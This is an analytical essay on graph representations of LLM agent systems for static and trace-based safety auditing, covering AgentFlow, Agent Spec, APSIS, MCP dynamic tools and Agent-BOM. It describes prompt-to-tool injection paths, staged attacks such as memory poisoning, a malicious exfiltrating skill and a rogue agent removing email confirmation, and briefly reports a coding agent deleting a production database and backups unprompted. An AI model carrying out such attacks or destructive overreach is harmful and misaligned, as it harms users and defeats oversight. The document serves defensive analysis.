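A count of nodes can't show that a graph is right, because an extractor that invents a tool for every function in the program would produce a high count. A useful test needs a reference graph for each project, so that researchers can count the invented and missing parts. Two members of the AgentFlow team compared the graphs with the source code, but Wang and colleagues report no error rates for nodes or edges. They also give a median of 208 nodes and 206 edges for the full collection of 5,399 programs, far above the 17 and 28 in the sample, without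 explaining the difference. The sample figures come after a step that sorts each tool's output into common categories, so the two sets of medians may be based on counts of different things.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the search for prompt-to-tool risks, which flagged 238 of the 5,399 programs. The query reports a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c if three conditions hold:

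1. Data can flow from p to a.
2. Control can pass from a to c.
3. The agent's output can enter the arguments of c.

This produced 4,357 findings. The most common danger was sending something to the outside world (129 projects), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41).

Two team members then checked a sample of 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path from the prompt to the tool was real, but the tool was less dangerous than the analyser assumed. Thirteen of these tools handled local files without writing or deleting anything, seven ran read-only database queries and five were restricted calculators. So the path was right in 98 of the 100 reports, which is encouraging for the graph, and most of the false alarms came from the list of sensitive tools.

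The team also looked at 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included custom wrappers around commands, tools that the program attaches while it runs, and LangGraph-specific ways of connecting state and tools. Recall also depends on how many such agents there are, and Wang and colleagues don't give that number. If the collection contained 5,000 of them, a 9% rate would mean 450 missed cases. The edges AgentFlow draws are usually real, so its errors are mostly missing edges, which are the dangerous kind for anyone who wants to use the graph to show that a system is safe.

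The query also doesn't distinguish control paths that pass through a policy node from those that don't. Its second condition accepts both, so the email program counts as a finding even though its tool always requires approval. An analyst could write a second query that treats guarded paths differently, as *Agentproof*'s deletion test already does for human nodes.

### Declaring the graph instead of recovering it

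All these tools reconstruct a graph from an existing program. The alternative is to write the graph first and generate the program from it. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a format from Oracle that works this way. A developer describes the agents, tools and workflows in a JSON file, and a program called an adapter turns the description into a working system in a particular framework.

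An Agent Spec workflow has separate edges for control and data. A control edge leads from one branch of a node to the next node, and a data edge connects a named output of one node to a named input of another. The format also sets some rules for execution. For example, control edges can't start two steps in parallel, and if two data edges lead to the same input, the input takes the value from the most recently executed node.

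In this format, the email system could have one agent node for the reader and another for the sender, followed by an `InputMessageNode` that pauses the run to get the person's answer. A `BranchingNode` would then choose the next step based on the answer's value, and a `ToolNode` would call `send_email`. In the unsafe version, a model interprets the answer, so an `LLMNode` would sit between the `InputMessageNode` and the `BranchingNode`. The two versions of the approval step would therefore have different graphs here, although they share one in *Agentproof*.

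The format can do this because an Agent Spec file contains no executable code. It has no routing functions, so a developer can't put a model call inside one. They could still hide a model call inside a tool, since the file records only a tool's name, description, inputs and outputs.

The graph represents other parts of the email system less well. Amini and colleagues list memory and data stores as future additions, so in the version they describe, the graph would show the notes store only through the tools that read and write it. All components of a workflow also automatically share a conversation, so the sender might read the reader's messages even if no data edge connects the two. An analyst who follows only the data edges would miss this.

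Oracle has continued to develop the format since its first release. Oracle's *Changelog* for version 26.1.0 lists adapters for LangGraph and AutoGen in the main Python package, and the LangGraph adapter supports MCP tools. Oracle has also added adapters for Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The 2025 experiments included CrewAI and Oracle's own framework, WayFlow. The format now has a component for a manager agent that directs workers.

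These adapters mostly convert Agent Spec files into framework agents, not the reverse. For example, LangChain's *Open Agent Spec* page documents a loader that builds a LangGraph agent from an Agent Spec file. WayFlow can also export its agents to the format, and Amini and colleagues mention converters from other frameworks. Writing such a converter involves the same difficulties as writing any extractor. An auditor who has a LangGraph program but no Agent Spec file still has to recover the graph.

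A declared graph avoids the usual extraction errors, provided that the adapter is correct and nobody changes the generated system by hand. It doesn't guarantee that the system behaves the same way in every framework. Amini and colleagues ran identical agent descriptions, with the same tools and models, in four frameworks. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, an agent with a web-browsing tool and the model Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.9% in AutoGen, 77.6% in LangGraph, 79.2% in WayFlow and 82.3% in CrewAI. With GPT-4.1 on simulated customer-service tasks, AutoGen instead had the highest success rate at 73.5% and CrewAI the lowest at 62.5%. On a database task that needed only a few steps, all four scored between 53.7% and 54.3%.

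Amini and colleagues attribute the customer-service differences to the frameworks' handling of prompts and tools. Each framework wraps the developer's prompt in its own instructions and has its own way of asking the model to call a tool. AutoGen also lacked support for models without built-in tool calling, which hurt its performance in the Llama test.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether a common graph determines behaviour. With the same graph, model and tools, scores on one test still varied by 27 percentage points. The experiment measured task success, not safety, and newer models may be less sensitive to the wording around a prompt. But if a framework's hidden instructions can change how often an agent answers correctly, they could plausibly also change how often it waits for approval.

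AutoGen and CrewAI couldn't run Agent Spec's fixed-step workflows at all, so Amini and colleagues report those results only for LangGraph and WayFlow. The version of the email system with an explicit branch after the person's answer is also a fixed-step workflow. To run it in AutoGen, a developer would have to turn it back into a conversation, and might lose the enforced approval.

### No canonical representation yet

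*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the 2026 survey by Dantas and others, describes three ways researchers represent an agent's plan: a trace of thoughts, actions and observations, as in ReAct; text with embedded tool calls; and a graph, as in LangGraph. Traces preserve the content of a plan but exist only after the model has produced it. Graphs are available before the run, but static checks need a finite graph fixed in advance, and most deployed agents make up their plans as they go. None of the three is the "canonical intermediate representation" that the survey finds missing.

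The survey also rates the evidence for the field's main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. The claim that static graph checks find structural defects in under a second gets the lowest rating, "Very Low", because the evidence comes only from *Agentproof*'s 18 workflows. This rating means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures.

AgentFlow appeared after the survey's main search ended in May 2026, but it doesn't fill the gap. It records the prompt that shapes a plan and the tools the plan may use, but not the plan itself. Tool builders also haven't agreed on how to represent an agent's architecture. *Agentproof*, AgentFlow and Agent Spec all claim to offer a unified representation, yet only AgentFlow has nodes for prompts and memory, and only Agent Spec specifies what happens when two steps write to the same input.

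## What is lost when the graph omits execution rules?

An extractor can get every node and edge right and still leave out how the framework runs them. Each framework's execution rules determine when a step runs, how the results of parallel steps are combined, and when a run stops. These rules can therefore determine whether an email is sent before anything has checked it. Developers often can't see the rules in their own code because they are part of the framework.

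### When a step fires

Suppose the developer of the LangGraph email system replaces human approval with two automatic checks. A `privacy` step looks for personal data in the draft. The fact check takes two steps: `collect` looks up sources, and `compare` compares the draft with them. Both checks lead to `send`:

- `sender` → `privacy` → `send`
- `sender` → `collect` → `compare` → `send`

No email should go out until both checks have finished. LangChain's *Graph API overview* describes how LangGraph runs steps in rounds called super-steps. Steps in the same round run in parallel, and a step becomes active when input arrives on an incoming edge. If `sender` runs in round 1, `privacy` and `collect` run in round 2. `send` then has input from `privacy`, so it runs in round 3, alongside `compare`. After `compare` finishes, `send` runs again in round 4. The system sends two emails, the first before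 the fact check is complete. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* shows the same double execution in a graph whose branches also differ in length.

If each check took one step, both results would reach `send` in the same round, and `send` would run once. So a developer who splits one check into two steps can accidentally cause a second email.

The developer can make `send` wait for both steps by writing `add_edge(["privacy", "compare"], "send")`. According to LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution*, this list form runs the joined step only after all the listed steps have finished. If either step never finishes, `send` never runs, which would be the safe way to fail here. LangChain's *Deferred nodes in LangGraph* announced another option, a node that waits for all parallel branches.

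Other frameworks have their own defaults for when a step with several inputs runs. In the Python version of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a step runs when any of its inputs is ready, while in the versions for other languages it waits for all of them. Steps in AutoGen's graph feature also wait for all inputs by default, according to Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)*, but the developer can switch a group of edges to "any".

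| Build | When `send` runs |
|---|---|
| LangGraph, two separate edges | after `privacy`, and again after `compare` |
| LangGraph, one list edge | once, after both checks |
| Strands, Python default | as soon as either check finishes |
| Strands, default in other languages | after both checks |
| AutoGen GraphFlow, "all" (default) | after both checks |
| AutoGen GraphFlow, "any" | as soon as either check finishes |

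A schema with only nodes and edges gives all six builds the same graph, but only three of them guarantee that both checks come first. The schema is therefore unfaithful for this property.

In LangGraph, a step can return a `Command` that names the next step, but LangGraph still follows any fixed edges from that step. Suppose the developer of the original system rewrites `approve` to return a `Command` leading to `send` or to the end, but forgets to delete an old fixed edge from `approve` to `send`. The email then goes out even if the person refuses. LangChain warns developers not to mix the two mechanisms. A schema that labels edges as fixed or conditional could expose the mistake, but *Agentproof* allows only one edge from `approve` to `send`, so its extractor could record only one of the two labels.

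LangGraph also restarts a paused step from the beginning of its function. If `approve` posts the draft to a chat channel before it calls `interrupt()`, the draft appears there twice. A duplicate post may be only a nuisance, but a payment made before the call would also be repeated.

### How parallel results combine

Suppose two readers, `web_reader` and `news_reader`, run in parallel and both write to `notes`. With the appending merge rule from the original example, both sets of notes are kept, though LangChain cautions that their order may vary. Without a merge rule, LangGraph can't determine which value to keep, so the run stops with an error, as LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains.

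The JavaScript version of LangGraph has untracked values, which it never saves to a checkpoint. Two writes to the same untracked value in one round normally raise an error, but if the developer sets `guard` to false, LangGraph silently keeps only the last write.

The silent loss is probably the worst outcome for safety. If `news_reader` found that the recipient was a known fraudster, the sender would draft the email without seeing the warning. An aborted run at least takes no further action. All three cases have the same nodes and edges: two readers, one slot and two writes.

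### When a run stops

Loops depend on execution rules too. Chen and colleagues describe their reconstruction of the $47,000 loop as a program that never halts.

In LangGraph, however, the loop would normally halt. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* uses almost the same two-node loop to illustrate the error that a run raises when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The default maximum in the JavaScript version is 25 super-steps. The missing exit is still a bug, because the run ends in an error and returns no result, but the loop could run up a $47,000 bill only if a developer had raised the limit or the steps were very expensive. The TypeScript version of Strands Agents, by contrast, sets no default limit on steps or time and warns the developer only once, so the same cycle can keep running and adding to the bill.

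### Putting the rules into the graph

Chen and colleagues respond to this problem by storing execution rules alongside the nodes and edges. Their analyser, APSIS, has a front end for each framework, which reads the workflow object and assigns it one of four execution models:

| Model | How the engine runs steps | Example of a rule that applies only here |
|---|---|---|
| `dataflow` | A step fires when its inputs arrive | A cycle needs an edge that can carry data out of it |
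| `bsp` (bulk-synchronous parallel) | Steps run in synchronised rounds | A join without a barrier is a bug if its parallel branches differ in length |
| `groupChat` | The engine passes messages among agents | A message needs a recipient that can handle it |
| `visual` | The engine runs a flow exported from a visual editor, such as Flowise or Langflow | A loop needs a special loop node to limit it |

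The barrier in synchronised rounds can also delay oversight. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, as described in *Workflow Builder & Execution*, no step of the next round starts until every step of the current round has finished. If a monitoring step detects a problem while a slow tool call is running in the same round, the step that reacts to its alert has to wait for the tool call to end.

The four models are fairly coarse. `visual` describes where a flow came from more than how its engine schedules steps. Frameworks that run steps when inputs arrive can also differ in how they use those inputs. deepset's *Pipeline Loops* describes two kinds of input in Haystack, a framework for building pipelines of components. A greedy input takes one value at a time and then discards it, while a lazy input accumulates values over several passes through a loop. APSIS has to record such differences on individual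 steps.

Its representation of a workflow is W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ):

- V is the set of steps. Each step has input and output ports, which are the places where values enter and leave.
- E is the set of edges, which come in six kinds: `data`, `control`, `cond` (one branch of a router), `tool` (which connects a tool to its caller), `handoff` (from one agent to another) and `subflow` (an embedded workflow).
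- Σ is the set of channels. Each has a merge rule, either `lastValue`, which keeps only the last write, or a custom function.
- κ gives each step one of eight kinds: agent, tool, router, loop, human, subflow, start or end.
- λ: V ∪ E → 2^Λ gives each step and edge a set of labels from a list Λ. (2^Λ means all the sets one can form from Λ.) A label can record that an input is mandatory, for example, or that a step's role is to coordinate others.

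The execution model is an addition to these five items. In the LangGraph email system, Σ contains `notes` with its appending merge rule, and the execution model is `bsp`.

### A bug pattern as a logical rule

APSIS turns W into a list of facts, such as writes(web_reader, notes), and searches them for twelve bug patterns. Each pattern consists of one or more Horn clauses, which are rules whose conclusion holds if all their conditions hold. The main clause for lost writes amounts to this:

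fire(c) ⇐ reducer(c, lastValue), writes(u, c), writes(v, c), concurrent(u, v)

concurrent(u, v) ⇐ u ≠ v, ¬reaches(u, v), ¬reaches(v, u)

Channel c has a bug if it keeps only the last write and two steps that might run in parallel both write to it. APSIS assumes that two different steps might run in parallel if no path leads from either one to the other. In the example with two readers, no path connects `web_reader` and `news_reader`, so APSIS reports `notes` if its merge rule is `lastValue`. With an appending rule, APSIS doesn't report `notes`, because the channel keeps earlier writes too.

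The published rule treats two steps as concurrent if no path connects them. This may raise a false alarm when a router always picks exactly one of two steps, because no path connects them even though they never run in parallel. More seriously, the rule would miss a lost write when a supervisor starts two workers at once and receives both results. The workers run in parallel, but each has a path to the other through the supervisor, so the rule does not treat them as concurrent. Supervisors with workers are a common design, so this gap could matter in practice.

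### What the study found

Chen and colleagues collected 861 bug reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs and excluded the rest, which came from configuration, the environment or the quality of the model. About a quarter of the workflow bugs were structural, meaning visible in the topology alone. The other three quarters depended on what individual steps and channels do. The structural share ranged from 16% for Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack, so the overall figure depends heavily on which frameworks contributed the most reports.

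The main test used 135 pairs of workflows from six frameworks. Each pair contains a workflow with a reported bug and the same workflow after the fix. A perfect analyser would flag every buggy version and none of the fixed ones.

| Method | Recall (share of buggy versions found) | False alarms on fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
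| CodeQL extended to read the exported graph | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS flagged about 113 of the 135 buggy versions and 11 of the fixed ones, a precision of 0.91. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. The language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) found a similar share of the bugs but flagged about half or more of the correct workflows, though newer models might do better.

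Chen and colleagues then removed the patterns that rely on labels and merge rules:

| Bug category | Recall, structural patterns only | Recall, all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Corrupted shared state | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Misrouted dispatch | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Unwired subflows | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Role and interrupt violations | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Broken data handoffs | 0.79 | 0.84 |
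| All bugs | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The largest drops are in the two categories that include this section's examples of lost writes, early joins and endless loops. This is good evidence that execution rules contain information missing from the nodes and edges, and that an analyser can use it.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source repositories. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, an example program summarised batches of documents in parallel and wrote all the summaries to a channel that had no merge rule. The program compiled, and it failed only on batches large enough to cause simultaneous writes.

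Some of the other bugs directly affect human oversight. In the OctoBot project, a shared slot for conversation identifiers let a person's approval resume the wrong run. In LlamaIndex, parallel branches used the same key for a person's response. In the email system, a similar bug could cause the system to send a different email from the one a person approved, even if the human node were in the right place in the graph.

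### What the numbers leave out

Chen and colleagues admitted a report to the benchmark only if the bug was reproducible, had a fix that the maintainers had accepted, and left a static signature in the graph that distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one. The recall of 0.84 is therefore the share of *graph-visible* bugs that APSIS finds. It does not measure how well APSIS finds failures without a signature, such as a model that misreads "fine, but wait until Monday". The claim that three quarters of bugs are invisible in the topology has the same limit, because the 783 bugs also had to leave a signature somewhere in the graph, its shared state or its labels.

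The zero for the frameworks' own validators is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. These validators do check for some problems. Microsoft says Agent Framework's validator, for example, looks for incompatible message types, unreachable steps and duplicate edges. But when a validator rejects a program, the developer sees the error and usually fixes it without filing a report. An issue tracker therefore mostly collects bugs the validator missed, so even a useful validator would likely score near zero.

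The precision figure depends on half of the test workflows being buggy. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 real workflows contain a bug. At the same rates, APSIS would find 84 of the 100 and raise false alarms on 72 of the other 900, so only 54% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a workflow that recently had a bug is probably harder to judge than an average one. The results from real repositories could have settled this, but Chen and colleagues report only the findings that maintainers confirmed or fixed, not how many alarms were wrong.

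The benchmark may also include some of the bug reports used to design the detectors. Chen and colleagues chose 31 reports for their popularity and diversity, derived the six bug categories from them and wrote detectors for those categories. They don't say that they excluded these reports from the benchmark. If many were included, recall on unfamiliar bugs could be lower than the benchmark result.

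The patterns also miss some dangerous workflows. Chen and colleagues open with an incident in which a coding agent in the Cursor editor used an over-privileged credential to delete a company's production database and its backups within seconds, with no confirmation step. None of the twelve patterns, as described, detects an irreversible action that lacks an approval step. The pattern for human checkpoints instead flags an approval that comes before any agent has done work, or two approvals in a row without a router between them. It would presumably flag a bank workflow that deliberately requires two signatures. Users can add their own rules, but the published recall applies only to the existing ones.

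### How structural patterns catch half the bugs

The structural patterns catch about 67 of the 135 benchmark bugs, or half, which is odd if only a quarter of the 783 bugs are structural. The benchmark's different mix of frameworks explains very little of this gap. Haystack, which has the highest share of structural bugs, supplies 19% of the benchmark but only 5% of the 783 bugs. But if every framework kept its original share of structural bugs, only about 39 of the benchmark bugs (29%) would be structural.

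A better explanation is that Chen and colleagues credited each bug to whichever detector fired, so a structural pattern could be credited with finding a behavioural bug if the bug also changed the graph's shape. The early `send`, for example, is caused by a rule about joins, but the unequal branches are visible in the topology. "Structural" also seems to cover more than bare nodes and edges in this test. Chen and colleagues call role and interrupt violations their most purely behavioural category, yet structural patterns found 78% of them. An analyser can find two approvals in a row using only the edges and the kind of each node, both of which are in the graph without λ.

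Despite the generous crediting, most of the 67 hits must depend on something that the fix changed. An alarm unrelated to the bug would usually remain after the fix, but APSIS raised alarms on only about 11 fixed versions with all its patterns switched on.

The extended version of CodeQL may better indicate the recall of a graph with no types or node kinds. It found only purely topological flaws, and its recall was 17%. Chen and colleagues built this baseline themselves and had little reason to optimise it, so the true recall for a bare graph probably lies between 17% and 50%.

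### A common schema or a union of frameworks?

Adding execution rules makes a schema more faithful but also larger. If the common schema has to include every framework's own rules for joins, merging and loops, it could become a union of all the frameworks. Analysts would then have to know each framework's rules again, which the common graph was meant to make unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues argue that their design avoids this because a new framework needs only its own front end. The front end can store extra information as attr(v, k, a), which means that step v has value a for attribute k. It translates framework-specific settings into general keys, so no pattern contains a framework's name. They also report that new framework releases have so far required updates only to the front ends.

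This keeps the list of predicates short, but each new key still adds to the schema, because attributes are part of it. A key also has no effect on the verdict until a pattern uses it. If a front end adds a key for LangGraph's deferred nodes, for example, someone still has to define precisely what the key means, make sure that other front ends use it in the same way, and update the pattern for early joins to check it.

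The patterns already contain rules for particular groups of frameworks, since a clause can apply to only one of the four execution models in the table above. APSIS also uses each framework's own type rules to check whether one step's output fits the next step's input, and in visual flows it allows for engines that convert values automatically. An analyst may therefore still have to read the framework's manual to learn why APSIS accepted a connection.

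But the union is much smaller than feared. APSIS uses four execution models and twelve patterns to cover more than 150 programming functions and node types from six frameworks. LangGraph and Agent Framework can share rules because both run in synchronised rounds. A missing merge rule in LangGraph and an early join in Flowise look different to developers, but Chen and colleagues treat both as cases where parallel steps corrupt each other's state. APSIS looks more like a union of a few families of frameworks, with exceptions stored on individual steps.

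Workflow nets, which come from research on business processes, offer another way to limit the growth. They describe a process as a Petri net, in which tokens move between places and a transition fires when all its input places hold a token. A join that waits for both checks becomes one transition with two inputs, and a join that accepts either check becomes two transitions with one input each. The rule is then part of the net's structure and needs no label. But Chen and colleagues point out that agent workflows also merge shared state through a separate rule for each channel and let a model choose some of the next steps. A plain net can't represent what a merge function does to two sets of notes, because its tokens carry no values.

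The evidence on new frameworks is encouraging but limited. One of the 36 new bugs is in parlant, a framework that was in neither the original survey nor the benchmark. Chen and colleagues "adapted" APSIS to the projects in that search but did not report how many keys or clauses they had to add. A stronger test would freeze the schema and the patterns, have another team write a front end for an unfamiliar framework, and count the changes they need before the old patterns find its bugs.

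## Which parts of an agent system exist only while it runs?

Some nodes and edges don't exist until a run, unlike execution rules, which are already in the framework's code and manual. Suppose the company that provides the notes server in the MCP build adds a `share_notes` tool, which emails a note to any address. The host's code hasn't changed, so a graph drawn from it stays the same, but the reader may now be able to send email without anyone's approval.

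### Tools that arrive during a run

The current MCP specification dates from July 2026. According to its tools page and the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a new tool reaches the model as follows:

1. The server declares `listChanged`, which means that it will announce changes to its tools.
2. The client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and sets `toolsListChanged` to true.
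3. When the tools change, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed` on that stream. This message doesn't contain the new tools.
4. The client sends `tools/list` again and receives the current list, which the host can then show to the model.

The second step is optional, and a server must not send notifications that the client hasn't requested. A client without a subscription receives the change only when it next requests the list. Every list includes a `ttlMs` value, a hint about how long the list stays fresh. The specification's example sets it to five minutes.

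The server's tools, the client's last copy of the list and the list given to the model can therefore all differ. Users of the Cursor editor complain about this in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*. One describes servers that start with a single discovery tool and register the rest once the user or agent opts in. If the client ignores the `list_changed` notification, the model gets only the discovery tool.

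The July revision restricts such designs. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) implies that a server could previously offer different tools on different connections. Now the tool list may change over time and may depend on the credentials sent with a request, but it must not depend on the connection or on earlier requests over it. This appears to rule out the discovery-tool design. It also helps analysts, because an extractor can call `tools/list` before a run and get the tools the agent would get at that moment. The extractor has to use the agent's own credentials, because an auditor's read-only credentials might return a shorter list and make the agent look safer than it is.

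A host can keep `share_notes` from the reader by passing on only tools whose names are on a fixed list. But the company could also change `write_notes` so it emails a copy of each note to someone. The tool's name, description and parameters would stay the same, so neither the list nor the graph would change.

Safeguards can also appear during a run. A server may answer a tool call with `input_required` and a question for the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol's July release announcement (2026), the database company Supabase gives the example of asking the user to confirm a query that would delete data. This approval step exists only in the server's replies, so a graph of the host omits it. The omission makes the system look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer error than making it look less dangerous.

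### How coding agents choose their tools

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found very different ways of deciding which tools the model gets:

| When the tool set is settled | Agents |
|---|---|
| At the start | Aider, Agentless, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| At the start, depending on configuration | SWE-agent, OpenHands |
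| Separately for each phase or graph node | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| During the session | Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode |
| Before every model call | Codex CLI |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, calls a function named `built_tools()` each time it sends a request to the model. The function picks up changes on MCP servers, newly enabled connectors and tools added during the session, so in principle every request could include a different set of tools. Gemini CLI can run an external program that prints a list of tool definitions. An extractor would have to run that program too, and might get a different list the next day.

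Prometheus is the easiest of the 13 systems to draw as a graph. It runs on a compiled LangGraph graph and gives each node its own tools. For example, the node that verifies a bug fix can only run commands, while the editing node has five file tools. Most of the other systems run on ordinary loops, so an extractor that reads workflow objects would find none in them.

The tools that work from source code don't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agent products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw from AgentFlow's scope. Custom orchestration, like the hand-written loop among the four builds, is therefore the least covered case, even though some of the most popular agents use it. OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, for example, each have more than 70,000 stars on GitHub.

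Rombaut examines part of this by hand, with AI assistance, and gives a file and line number for each finding. This makes the findings easy to check, but they describe versions from early 2026, and some of these agents change quickly. Claude Code is missing from this analysis too, because Anthropic hadn't published its source code.

### Sub-agents and routes that the model names

Five of Rombaut's 13 agents let the model create sub-agents. In Codex CLI, the model calls `spawn_agent` with a task it has written, and can later send the sub-agent more input or close it. A setting limits how deeply sub-agents can nest. Nobody knows before the run how many sub-agents the model will create or what instructions it will give them.

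An analyst can still draw one summary node for all possible sub-agents, with every tool any of them might get and a control edge back to itself. This is sound as long as no sub-agent can get a tool outside that set, but it isn't very precise. If one sub-agent reads web pages and another sends email, the summary node appears to do both, so a rule against one agent doing both will raise a false alarm.

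OpenCode allows a more precise graph because its code defines the kinds of sub-agent in advance (build, plan, explore and general), each with its own permissions. The model decides only which kind to start, so an analyst can draw one node for each kind.

Routes raise a similar problem. In the hand-written loop from the first section, the line `tools[reply.tool](**reply.args)` runs whichever tool the model names. The name doesn't exist until the model writes it, but it has to match an entry in the `tools` dictionary, which has two entries for each agent, so the analyst can draw both edges in advance. If the developer had instead written `getattr(toolbox, reply.tool)`, which looks up any function in a Python module by name, the model could call every function in the module, including helper functions that the developer never meant to offer. Similarly, when a tool hands work to an agent by name,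 the analyst can draw its edges in advance only if the code limits which names it accepts.

### The shell tool

The agent mini-swe-agent has one tool, a Bash shell, which it uses to read, search and edit files and to run programs. Moatless Tools has 37 kinds of action for roughly the same work. A graph of mini-swe-agent needs only two nodes, an agent and a tool, but mini-swe-agent can do at least as much as an agent with a far larger graph.

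Suppose the developer of the email system replaces the reader's `web_search` with a shell, so that it can download pages from the command line. In the graph, `shell` replaces `web_search` and nothing else changes. But the reader might now also send email with a command-line mail program, or write and run a script that calls another language model, which would in effect create a new agent. The deletion test for unapproved emails still passes, because the graph has no edge from `shell` to `send_email`.

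Whether the reader can send email this way depends on where the shell runs. It can't from a container without network access, but it probably can from a laptop with a configured mail account. Both arrangements are common among coding agents. Rombaut found that SWE-agent, OpenHands and three others run commands in Docker containers, while Gemini CLI and OpenCode run them directly on the user's machine.

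A schema can capture much of this difference by giving the shell node attributes that list the files, network addresses and credentials it can reach. The analyst then draws an edge from the shell to each of these resources. This is sound and fairly precise for a tightly restricted container. On an unrestricted laptop, it connects the shell to nearly everything, which is correct but makes most checks fail.

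These attributes may also change during a run. Codex CLI restricts the shell through the operating system, but its `request_permissions` tool lets the model request wider access during a session. A second model also scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and Codex CLI blocks calls that score above 80. Some edges therefore exist only if the second model scores the call at 80 or below.

### Graphs built from records of runs

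An analyst can build the graph from a record of what an agent did rather than a prediction of what it might do. This record is usually a trace, which consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end times and the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for such records, has conventions for AI agents, but they are still marked "Development" and may change.

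OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `retrieval`, and set out how strongly each piece of information is needed:

| Level | Examples for an agent call |
|---|---|
| Required | the operation and the model provider |
| Required under certain conditions | the agent's name and ID, the requested model, the conversation ID, the type of any error |
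| Recommended | token counts, sampling settings, why the model stopped |
| Only if the developer opts in | system instructions and messages |

A later version of the OpenTelemetry page adds a span for whole workflows and separates calls to remote agents from calls within the same process.

For a run of the email system, the default record might contain a span for the reader with three `web_search` calls and one `write_notes` call inside it, followed by a span for the sender with `read_notes` and `send_email`. An analyst can recover most of the control edges from this record. Data edges are harder to recover because the record doesn't include the messages. It also doesn't link `write_notes` to `read_notes`, so the analyst has to know that both tools use the same store. The human approval may be missing, since none of the predefined operations represents an approval.

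OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the list of tools available to the model opt-in. By default, the trace does not record a tool that the agent had but never called. A reader with access to `share_notes` therefore looks the same in the trace as a reader without it until it calls the tool.

Activity inside a tool server used to be hard to connect with the rest of the trace. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, the July version documents how a client can send a trace identifier with each request, so the server's spans can join the host's trace. The developers of both the client and the server have to support this.

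*AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, uses a language model to recover the structure that the spans leave out. It splits a long log into overlapping windows, extracts a small graph from each one, and merges the results. The node types are agent, task, tool, input, output and human, and one edge type records that a person or agent intervened in a task. Every node and edge links to the log lines that support it, so a user can quickly check whether the model made it up. The links don't help users find omissions, because a missing edge has no link, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often the extraction misses something.

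### Agent-BOM

The most detailed attempt to combine both kinds of graph is Agent-BOM, an agent bill of materials proposed by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. Its graph is B = (A, V, E, α), where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E ⊆ V × V the edges, and α a function that attaches security attributes, such as whether a source is trusted. The nodes form two layers:

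- The static layer contains things that exist before a run or between runs: agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory.
- The runtime layer contains external inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations.

Edges within the runtime layer record how one state led to the next. Edges between the layers record, for example, that an action invoked a tool or that the context includes something from memory. Other edges record messages and delegation between agents.

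Li and colleagues designed the graph to answer six questions after an incident:

1. Where did the risk enter the system?
2. How did it develop during the run?
3. Did it persist, for example in memory?
4. Did it spread to other agents?
5. Why did the dangerous action happen?
6. What harm did it actually cause?

An audit rule starts at a suspicious node, follows edges backward to find the source and forward to find the effects, and then tests conditions on the attributes along the path. Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each risk on a list from the security organisation OWASP. They implemented the system as a plugin for OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model, and staged four attacks:

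| Attack | What happened |
|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | The agent stored a deletion command as a maintenance rule and later ran it, deleting its workspace |
| Malicious skill | A supposed weather skill read sensitive files and sent them to an outside address |
| Altered message | A tampered task changed one agent's role and then spread to another |
| Rogue agent | An agent persuaded another to store a rule that allowed email without user confirmation |

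The memory attack shows what the runtime layer adds. A static graph of OpenClaw contains the agent, its memory and its execution tool, and is the same before and after the attack. In the Agent-BOM graph, the audit starts at the execution tool, finds the deletion command in its input, and follows the edges back through the agent's decision and reasoning to an entry in long-term memory. From there, it reaches the message that planted the command in an earlier session. An investigator with only the later session's log would see a deletion with no apparent cause.

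This is useful evidence that the schema can represent such attacks, but weaker evidence of how well the audits would work on new incidents. Li and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and based the rules on the same list of risks. They report no runs without an attack, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Some rules also require more than a graph search, such as a judgement about whether a goal has drifted from the user's request.

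A table in the paper rates Agent-BOM against nine other kinds of representation, including logs, traces and software inventories. Only Agent-BOM gets full marks on all six questions. But the authors designed Agent-BOM, wrote the questions for it and did the rating themselves, so the table mostly shows their design goals.

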